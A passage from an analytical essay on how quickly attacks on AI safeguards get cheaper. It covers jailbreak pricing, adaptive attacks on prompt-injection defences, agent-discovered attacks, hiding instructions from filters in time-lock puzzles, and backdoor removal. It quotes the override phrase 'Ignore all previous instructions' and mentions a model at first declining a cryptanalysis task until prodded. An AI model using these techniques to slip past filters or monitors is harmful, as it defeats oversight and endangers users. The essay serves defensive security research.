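These prices depend heavily on the definition of cost. For Grok's cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a price of $24, again the average spending per jailbreak found. But many of those jailbreaks may be variations on one idea, and an attacker needs only one reliable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests and retests the promising ones on about a hundred, stopping at the first success. That attacker would spend $206, while one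 who skipped the quick screening would spend $954. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is more than five doublings, as large as the whole margin of the filter in the opening example.

The figures cover only what the developers charge for using their models. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took expert work to build. An attacker without it would have to spend more, although *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that anyone could find some of the building blocks with about 15 minutes of searching.

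FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Other companies already use all the defences this requires. The standard doesn't set a minimum attack cost, and FAR.AI stresses that a model that meets it may still be insecure. A model that fails can be attacked for a few hundred dollars, but nobody has yet measured the cost of attacking one that passes.

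### What a failed search proves

The figure of $14,200 comes from a search that found nothing. Suppose a fraction *p* of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is

(1 − p)^1000

If *p* were 1%, this chance would be about 1 in 23,000, so 1,000 failures would practically rule out 1%. If *p* were 0.1%, the chance would be 37%, so 1,000 failures would prove very little. By convention, we rule out any *p* for which the chance is below 5%, which here means any *p* above about 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. More generally, after *n* tries without a success, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

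An attacker drawing combinations at random would therefore need at least 333 tries on average. Multiplying that by the cost of testing one combination gives a lower bound on the attack's average cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues use the same rule in a longer formula that also accounts for screening and for similar combinations.

Such a bound mostly reflects how hard the testers searched. The team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in any domain or for Grok 4.5 in biology, and it gives the same figure of $14,200 for both. Fable may be far harder to break than Grok is in biology, but the test can't show this.

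In the simple version, the bound is a third of what the testers spent on failed attempts. To show that an attack costs at least $1 million, they would have to spend $3 million without success. Doubling the bound would double their spending, so doubling it ten times would take about 1,000 times as many tests. Cryptographers can instead learn from attacks on shortened ciphers, but testers who can only count failures have no equivalent method.

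The bound is also an average. If 0.3% of combinations worked, one attacker in four would find a working one within the first 100 tries. The bound applies only to attackers who choose at random from this collection of techniques.

### How much an expert's knowledge is worth

The red-teamer's 500 combinations used the same techniques as the random ones, but succeeded much more often.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Improvement in hit rate |
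|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | 12 times, or 3.6 doublings |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | 26 times, or 4.7 doublings |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | unknown |

Knowing which techniques to combine thus lowered the attack cost by about four doublings. If a developer had measured Gemini's attack cost by random search and allowed a margin of four doublings, someone already working in the field in July 2026 would have used up the whole margin without any new discovery or cheaper hardware.

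Using an expert probably reduces costs somewhat less than it improves the hit rate. More of the expert's combinations pass the first stage and go on to longer tests, so each costs more to check on average, and the expert's time isn't free. The successes also overlap, because the expert kept returning to the same few effective techniques. But the expert chose one set of combinations for all models and domains, and had to spread them evenly over the 23 core techniques. An attacker targeting a single model could concentrate on what worked best against it.

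Across the ten pairs of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the expert nearly always did well in the same domains as random search, and mostly found more attacks that worked there. A cheap random search could therefore show which domains were weak for these two models, but it was a poor guide to how weak they were.

### How a test can flatter the defence

In a sample of 600 responses that team members labelled by hand, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates applied equally to every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score 69%, below the 75% bar. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the bar.

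In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only 67%. The effect on scores must be smaller than this, since the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. The judge probably misses mainly borderline answers. Still, some of the attacks that failed in biology may have been more effective than their scores suggest.

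Timm and colleagues say the misses don't change how the models rank, which seems right for Grok and Gemini. There is no way to check this for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. None of the 200 labelled responses from their earlier versions, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, was a real success, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many successes the judge would miss for these models.

Some errors make the attack look better than it is. For example, FAR.AI did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave discusses research on whether jailbreaking makes a model less capable. One study found that accuracy fell by up to 92%, while more recent work found almost no loss in the newest models. Gleave advises against relying on such a loss for safety.

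Testing a defence only against attacks that its designers already know is a bigger problem than the judge. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and designed attacks specifically for each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most were meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. The attacks repeated a loop of proposing inputs, seeing how the system responded, and changing the best ones. The team ran the loop with several methods, including reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model suggested the changes.

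Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two that rely on special instructions to the model had let through as little as 1% of attacks from a fixed list. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, went from 2% to 96%.
- Circuit Breakers, which trains the model against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test.
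- Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth, PIGuard, held out somewhat better, at 71%.

Tests of MELON, another of the 12 defences, isolate how much it helps attackers to know a defence's design. MELON runs the model a second time on a harmless task and looks for actions that should not have appeared again. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about this check and 95% of the time when they knew the design.

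People found stronger attacks than the automated search did. The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who together broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same set, so testing with it alone would have made almost a third of these scenarios look safe.

Nasr and colleagues did not measure the resources their attacks required. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence worked at all. They say that a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in the way a cipher is. Their results can't be converted into doublings, but they show that a defence can hold attackers to a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks and still be broken with resources that a research team easily has.

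FAR.AI's test also used a fixed list of attacks, though a long one. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running these for every combination and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which the team had only a lower bound.

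Fable's first weeks suggest that the bound deserves little confidence. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak and the model returned on 1 July, about two weeks before FAR.AI tested it. Before the model's return, Franco (2026) concluded in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Because of this timing, his study doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, but it does show that persistent attacks can achieve things a fixed list may not.

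Gleave thinks a determined expert can break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, four weeks of full-time work would cost $16,000, slightly more than the lower bound. By that estimate, the best-defended models of July 2026 were about six doublings more expensive to break than Gemini, which cost $278 on average. One person with some savings could still afford it.

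## Estimating how fast attacks will get cheaper

The filter in the opening example lasted two and a half years because its attack cost halved every six months. For a real safeguard, somebody has to estimate the halving time. The first step is to fix the target, meaning one version of one model with one set of safeguards, and to fix the definition of success. Whenever someone finds a cheaper attack that meets the definition, the tester records its date and cost. The tester then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost:

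log₂(cost) = *a* − *t*/*H*

Here *t* is the time since the first measurement, *a* is the line's starting value and *H* is the halving time. With base-2 logarithms, each one-unit drop in the line represents one halving.

Suppose the best attack on the filter costs $64,000 at first, $32,000 after 8 months, $4,000 after 12 and $2,000 after 20. The fitted halving time is 3.7 months, but four points are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% range runs from 1.8 months to no decline. The 80% range runs from 2.5 to 7 months, and over two years the fast end gives about six more halvings than the slow end. The real uncertainty is greater because these ranges assume that the points deviate from the fitted line independently, whereas new attacks usually build on old ones.

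The estimate also depends on the fitting method. One method attributes all the scatter to the costs, another attributes it all to the dates, and a third divides it between them. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every...* applies all three to the cost of reaching a given score on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark, and gets halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months. Over a year, the slowest rate would cut the cost 31-fold and the fastest about 3,200-fold.

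The number of steps needed for an attack may not halve at a steady rate, even when the target never changes and the records are exact. The record for attacking seven-round AES was 2^116 steps in 2010, 2^99 in 2013 and about 2^90 in July 2026, so the estimated halving time depends on which years we use.

| Period | Halvings | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2013 | 17 | 2 months |
| 2013 to June 2026 | 0 | no decline |
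| 2013 to July 2026 | 8 to 10 | 16 to 21 months |
| 2010 to July 2026 | 25 to 27 | 7 to 8 months |

In June 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have used either of the first two rows, but neither would have predicted the drop in July. A fitted line is useful for projecting steady progress, but the margin needs a separate allowance for sudden drops.

### Few safeguards stay the same for long enough

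The records for AI safeguards are much poorer. Developers patch hosted models when someone reports a jailbreak, and they replace the models every few months. FAR.AI's prices from the summer of 2026 give one data point per model. Getting a second would require the developer to keep the same version available with its safeguards unchanged.

Some researchers have rerun attacks of different ages on the same models. *JailMeter* (2026) compares 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, and finds that newer models are generally harder to jailbreak, especially when compared with older models in the same family. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes an automated system that turns published papers into working attacks. The strongest of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on up to eight of ten models. Both studies measure success rates, so neither gives a halving time.

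*JailMeter*'s finding is consistent with attacks still getting cheaper. The halving time describes how quickly the cost of attacking a fixed target falls. If a developer keeps improving its safeguards, attacks may cost more on each new model even as they get cheaper on every model already released.

Open-weight models would make better targets, since developers can't patch a copy that a tester has already downloaded. Researchers could run attacks from several years on the same few models and record how much computation each needs to reach the same success rate, as Ehghaghi and colleagues did for three attacks. Until someone does this, we can only estimate each cause of cheaper attacks separately.

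### Cheaper models

The best data are on the price of AI itself. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. For example, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

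The rate varies with the task and with how new the ability is. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, or a halving time of 3.6 to 5.2 months. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

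Many attacks use a second model to rewrite requests, judge the answers or search for new methods. This trend makes that part of an attack cheaper, because the attacker can always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough. They can't switch the target, though. FAR.AI's price of $278 for a universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro is what Google DeepMind charges for using that model, so it won't fall to $21 after a year unless Google DeepMind cuts its prices or someone finds a jailbreak with fewer queries.

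| What the attacker pays for | Halving time |
|---|---|
| Work that any sufficiently capable model can do | 3.2 months on average (1.9 for a new ability, 5.4 two years later) |
| Computing hardware | about 19 months |
| Answers from the target model | depends on the developer's prices |
| An expert's time | no steady fall |

The hardware figure comes from Roodman and Bye's comparison, in which the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing power. The hardware figure is close to the 18 months that Lenstra and Verheul assumed in 2001. The hardware row is the relevant one for a fine-tuning attack, because the attack has to run on one particular model.

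The part of an attack's cost that falls most slowly soon makes up most of the total. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, of which $9,000 pays for a helper model and $1,000 for an expert. After a year at Epoch AI's rate, the helper model costs about $700 and the whole attack $1,700, a fall of 2.6 halvings. After two years the total is about $1,050, and it can't drop below $1,000 while the expert is needed. If a model can do the expert's work, that $1,000 starts falling too.

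An attacker may also not care which model they use. If an open-weight model becomes capable enough for their purpose, they can use it instead of attacking the hosted model's safeguards. Attacking the hosted model then costs the same, but its safeguards prevent less harm.

### AI agents that invent attacks

In 2026 researchers began to automate the search for better attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received 33 published attack algorithms and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, about a hundred times per run. They worked on attacks like GCG, which require access to the target's weights.

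One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that filters dangerous messages. The researchers tested the algorithms on 40 requests about weapons that the agents hadn't seen. The best published algorithm got 48% of them past the filter. Two separate runs by Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that got 75% and 80% past it. Each attack could use up to 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, perhaps a quarter of an hour's work for one modern GPU.

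In another test, the agents developed their algorithms on three small models unrelated to the final target, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. Their best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published algorithm succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude, so the ability wasn't limited to one developer's model.

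Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning known methods. Agents that started with only the original GCG algorithm did much worse, even though they could search the internet. *Claudini* therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents could do. The results also suggest that each published attack helps the next search by giving agents another method to combine.

The experiment held the targets and the computation budget fixed, which meets most of the requirements for estimating a halving time. But we also need to know how much less computation the newer algorithms take to reach the same success rate, and the experiment measured only how much more often they succeed on the same budget. The older algorithms might reach 80% with twice the budget, with a thousand times the budget, or never.

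*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) automates the search for weaknesses in Claude Code and Codex, programming tools that can edit files and run commands. Its attacking agents record why each attack works, what conditions it needs and what evidence would disprove the explanation. Given a single attempt at each new case, they succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best of five earlier search methods. They also used about 30% fewer test attacks to prepare, which is about half a doubling in efficiency.

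Two details make that improvement less impressive. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whereas the earlier methods prepared their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max, so some of the gain may come from the choice of model. The ready-made attacks published with the three benchmarks succeeded 37% of the time on average without any search, better than any of the five earlier methods. The explanations may be more useful to defenders. When Mao and colleagues fixed the conditions that the attacks relied on, the success rate on one benchmark fell by 41 percentage points.

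### What the cryptanalysis of July 2026 implies

AI's effect on the discovery of attacks is easier to measure in cryptography, because the targets don't change and researchers state how much work an attack takes. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported several results by Claude Mythos Preview besides those on HAWK and AES.

| Target | Best earlier attack | New attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps | 26 doublings |
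| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2^99 steps | 200 to 800 times faster | 7.6 to 9.6 doublings |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of chosen messages and 2^86 steps | under 2^30 messages and an hour on a desktop computer | at least 68 doublings in data, roughly 45 in work |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions | practical | no figure given |

LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices. The estimate of 45 doublings for LEA assumes that a desktop computer can do around 2^40 encryptions in an hour. The model also improved attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and on the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, but each by less than a factor of ten, or about three doublings.

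These searches needed little expert help. The person who supervised the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but didn't specialise in lattices, the branch of mathematics behind the scheme. Several copies of the model worked together, and one found a way to use the decisive idea after another had dismissed it. In the AES project, the model at first declined to try, saying nothing easy was left to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher told it to look for new ideas anyway. After three more short messages like this, it worked alone for three days until it found the main idea. The final attack took a few more days. The AES project cost about as much as the HAWK project.

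Lenstra assumed in his forecasts that the research community, and so the pace of cryptanalysis, would stay much the same. He and Verheul assumed that better factoring methods would halve the work every 18 months. At that rate, halving the work 26 times would have taken 39 years. Claude Mythos Preview reduced the work of attacking HAWK-256 by that much in about 60 hours.

Cryptographers who knew HAWK well thought this comparison overstated the model's contribution. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thinks only a modest step was missing. Later the same week, a human reached similar results. If these cryptographers are right, most of the 26 doublings came from years of human work that had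 not yet reduced the computation needed for an attack, and the model supplied the last step.

Who deserves the credit makes little difference to a security margin. The computation needed to attack HAWK fell by the full 26 doublings when someone supplied that step, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from the standardisation process. Doubling the key size would have restored its strength but made it too inefficient to compete with other schemes. Ducas says the designers had knowingly taken a risk for efficiency and "went one step too far".

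Other models have some of the same ability. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), Schneier discusses a benchmark of 191 cryptanalysis tasks. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. Those results may partly reflect what the models had read in training, but each model also broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical attack. One of the five, GLM-5.2, has open weights, so its developer can't stop attackers from using it. Schneier calls the results early but worth watching. Zhang's *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that cryptographers must now keep reassessing any confidence based on years of failed attacks, because the tools for finding attacks are improving.

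That seems right, though we can't calculate a new halving time from the table, because Anthropic selected which results to report and we don't know how many searches failed. We also don't know whether the gains will continue at this pace or slow down once models have found what people overlooked. The largest gains came on a new scheme and on ciphers that have had less attention than AES. The gains were much smaller on AES, Salsa20 and SHA-1, which cryptographers have studied for many years. AI safeguards are newer than any of these and have been studied less, so large drops in the cost of attacking them would not be surprising.

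Such searches will also get cheaper as models do. At Epoch AI's average rate, a search that costs $100,000 in July 2026 would cost about $7,700 in July 2027 and $600 in July 2028. Lenstra treated cheaper hardware and better methods as independent, but in AI-driven research they are linked, because more people can run more searches when capable models get cheaper.

The time needed to check results may slow the improvement of attacks in cryptography. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was correct, because nobody can run an attack of 2^90 steps. A jailbreak is quicker to check, because the tester can run it and read the answer.

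### Attacks that nobody publishes

All these estimates rely on attacks that people have disclosed. If private attackers are ahead, the true attack cost is lower than the published one. If progress is steady and the cost halves every 3.2 months, a six-month lead makes the published cost about two doublings too high. A single secret discovery can create a much larger gap. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and made it public on 28 July. Between those dates, anyone who relied on published attacks overestimated the attack cost of HAWK-256 by 26 doublings.

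The researchers in that case had good reasons to wait, and such delays may become common. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, says rumours spread for about ten days after Anthropic privately shared its lattice attack. When Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that cryptographers had formed CIRG, there was still no public evidence of a practical break, and outsiders could not tell how much of the rumour to believe.

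Criminals and spies have a different reason for secrecy, which the essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out in a simple model. Using a jailbreak makes it more likely that the developer will notice and block it. Meanwhile models keep getting more capable, so a jailbreak that still works next year will be worth more than it is now. Let *L* be the time after which a saved jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working, and *D* the time in which models' capability doubles. The essay assumes that the value of a working jailbreak rises by one unit with each such doubling, so after a wait of *w* months its expected value is

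*V*(*w*) = 2^(−*w*/*L*) × (1 + *w*/*D*)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is then worth. The best time to wait is the *w* that makes *V* largest, which is

*w* = *L*/ln 2 − *D*, or about 1.44*L* − *D*

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay sets *D* to 4.3 months, which is the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete, according to the research group METR. With that value, waiting is better if *L* is longer than about three months. If *L* is a year, the attacker should wait 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value.

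The result depends heavily on *L*, which nobody has measured for jailbreaks. The essay mentions an estimate that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years before someone discloses them. With *L* at five years, the attacker's best waiting time under the formula is almost seven years, and few criminals would wait that long. The formula leaves out any need the attacker has for money now and assumes that jailbreaks keep gaining value at the same pace indefinitely. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

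The essay also argues that the attack cost could drop quickly even if nobody has a stockpile of secret methods. Many people with the skills to build strong attacks may not have tried yet because models are not useful enough to them. If more capable models attract these people, the cost could drop within a few months. Past records would not help predict this drop, because they reflect the efforts of people who were already interested.

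### A hidden cost that has faded

The older research that Gleave discussed found that some jailbreaks make the model less capable. This "jailbreak tax" gave defenders some protection that the measured cost of an attack didn't reflect.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested how much of a model's capability remains after a jailbreak. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave each model harmless questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of phrasing the request and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as it needed, and about 2% under the strongest attack in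 the study.

Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encode the request, and weaker models often fail to decode it. *JailMeter* similarly reports that small models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks only because they can't follow the instructions. Models lose this accidental protection as they improve.

The change matters little on a single question. With Haiku 4.5, an attacker gets 67% of the normal number of correct answers and so needs about one and a half times as many questions, which is 0.6 of a doubling. With Opus 4.6, the figure is 92%, and the extra effort is 0.1 of a doubling. But dangerous projects have many steps. If ten steps must all go right and each suffers the loss independently, the chance of success halves 5.8 times for Haiku 4.5 and 1.2 times for Opus 4.6. The defender would therefore lose more than four doublings of protection between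 the weaker model and the stronger one, even if the price of a jailbreak stayed the same.

That calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a loss measured on exam questions carries over to practical work. Opus 4.6 lost more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of the model without refusal training lost 40% on average. The study also covers only one family of models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues, like Gleave, still advise against relying on such losses for safety. The loss on short questions is already close to zero, so reducing it further can't make attacks much cheaper, but the loss on long tasks may still fall.

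## Checking whether more defence makes attacks disproportionately harder

The main objection to security margins for AI is that AI safeguards may have no equivalent of a cipher's key length, where adding one bit doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user. A developer might calculate that a filter needs to double the attacker's work twenty more times, then find that each doubling takes at least as much extra effort from the defender as from the attacker.

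*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that attackers of language models have the advantage because bloggers can find and maintain working jailbreaks, while a new defence takes substantial work and often fails against other kinds of attack. For 22 months, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models. These examples show that a typical attack takes less work than a typical defence, but not how much harder attacks would become if defenders did a hundred times as much work.

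### The growth test

To find out, a tester would raise the defender's spending in steps and measure the cost of the best attack after each one. Call the spending *D* and the attack cost *A*. With a cipher key, *A* grows exponentially, doubling each time the defender adds a fixed amount to *D*. A less favourable possibility is a power law:

*A* = *c* × *D*^*s*

Here *c* is a constant, and each doubling of spending adds *s* doublings to the attack cost. If *s* is 1, the attack cost grows in proportion to spending, and if *s* is 0, extra spending doesn't raise it. The spending needed for a given margin depends heavily on *s*.

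| How attack cost grows | What ten more doublings require |
|---|---|
| Exponentially, as with a cipher key | a 138-bit key instead of a 128-bit one |
| Power law, *s* = 2 | 32 times the spending |
| Power law, *s* = 1 | 1,000 times the spending |
| Power law, *s* = ½ | a million times the spending |
| Flat | no amount is enough |

RSA falls between the first two rows. When the key length increases from 1024 to 2048 bits, each doubling of the user's computation doubles the attacker's computation at least ten times.

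Any measure of an AI safeguard's burden has to include slower answers and refusals of honest requests, as well as computation. A filter may cost little to tighten and still become unusable after being tightened two or three times.

### Larger models and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, came closest to running this test. They used models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and turned most of them into classifiers for simple tasks such as detecting spam, where it is easy to tell whether an attack has worked.

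Increasing model size alone did not reliably make attacks harder. On film reviews, an attack that almost always fooled the smallest model in one family fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, the attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth the size. Ehghaghi and colleagues later found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the type of attack.

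Adversarial training worked more consistently. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added the attacked examples to the training data and retrained it. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

The team then measured how much computation an attacker would need to reach a 2% success rate on the spam task as the defender kept training. At every model size, doubling the training less than doubled the attacker's computation, meaning *s* was below 1. Doubling the attacker's computation ten more times would therefore take over 1,000 times as much training.

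Even that result depends on the defender training against the right attack. The models were trained against GCG, which here added its string to the end of a message. Moving the string slightly earlier left large models with most of their protection and small models with less. Moving it to the beginning left no model reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues are more hopeful about larger models, because the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that continued, attacking a very large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Even then, a defender could need a lot of compute to build a margin, because the amount depends on how much harder each further doubling of training makes attacks.

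*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the same data to estimate how much computation for adversarial training different models need to withstand a fixed attack. This computation grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The computation for the original training grew faster, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of that computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

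Adversarial training used only 0.03% of the computation that went into the original model, so a developer could do 1,000 times as much and still use less than a third of that computation. If Howe and colleagues' slope held that far, which nobody has tested, the computation needed for an attack would double somewhat fewer than ten times. That would be a useful margin, but only against attacks similar to those in the training.

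Canale's own experiments show how much this condition matters. He planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour, in models of five sizes. When the trainers knew the trigger, they could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples. General safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five sizes.

### More time to reason

A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. This requires no retraining and tends to improve ordinary answers too. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

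Longer reasoning worked well as a defence when the rules were clear. In one test the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring planted text meant to make it answer 42. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An automated attacker soon found wordings that the model could answer without clearly breaking its rules, and longer reasoning doesn't help when the rules are unclear.

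The same team had 40 people try to break one of the models at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, about twice as many. The three levels in between hardly differed, and each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the data can't show whether still more reasoning would double the number again.

Results for open-weight models are similar. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning allowance of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Over that range, QwQ-32B went from resisting about 35% of prompt injections to about 75%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 2.6 times as many attempts, or 1.4 doublings. The defender would have used more than seven doublings of reasoning to achieve that,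 so *s* is about 0.2. Refusal rates for harmful requests stayed flat, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% at every allowance.

Longer reasoning weakened security if attackers could read it. With R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt injections that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%, because the model had more chances to repeat or follow the planted instruction. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret has leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, but a planted command may do no harm if the model rejects it before acting.

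*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for the mixed results. It hypothesises that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, and so helps models more if they are already robust. If this is right, developers should combine longer reasoning with adversarial training and not expect longer reasoning alone to make a weak model robust.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

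Developers usually make filters much smaller than the models they protect, to save time and money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that this size difference can leave a gap that no filter design can close.

Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but that take a set amount of time to solve. In the standard example, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time:

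solution = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The number *n* is the product of two secret primes. The creator knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

The argument then has four steps:

1. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and disguises the result as a string of random bits.
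2. A program that writes innocent messages makes random choices between words. The attacker runs such a program with the disguised puzzle supplying the choices, and gets a message that looks innocent.
3. The model works backwards from the message to the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't tell the message from an honest user's, so it must either accept both or block both.

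Here the attacker has the advantage that cryptographers usually have. Doubling the time needed to solve the puzzle takes the attacker very little extra work and doubles the filter's work. But the model also has to solve the puzzle, so the attacker can't make it too hard for the model. That is why the theorem doesn't rule out filters with resources comparable to the model's.

The theorem also proves only that such a model exists. The model in the proof searches for hidden puzzles because the researchers designed it to, and ordinary models don't. Still, ordinary models can do a little decoding that a small filter may not do. When Ball and colleagues encoded about 1,100 known jailbreaks in simple ways, the share that got past the filter Llama Guard 2 rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding. A second filter let 79% through before encoding, and encoding raised that by at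 most 13 percentage points.

A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers. These filters can fail even if they run for longer than the model, but only when the harm is much harder to recognise than to produce. The researchers' example is a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They accept that output filtering is easy if a checker can readily see that an answer is dangerous.

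They conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This goes further than the theorems, which show that no fast external filter is guaranteed to work for every possible model. A developer only has to protect one particular model, and can examine its weights and internal activity. A filter as expensive to run as the model would roughly double the cost of each answer, which might be acceptable for the most dangerous subjects. There is no proof that such a filter would work or that it must fail.

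### Repairs against an endless supply of attacks

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims more broadly that every fixed set of guardrails misses some adversarial prompt. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. The unprovable statements in his argument are about the length of the programs that can produce a given prompt. It isn't clear why such a prompt would get past a filter, since a filter that blocked everything, for example, would stop it. Developers also don't have to leave their guardrails fixed, and Vassilev recommends updating them as new attacks appear.

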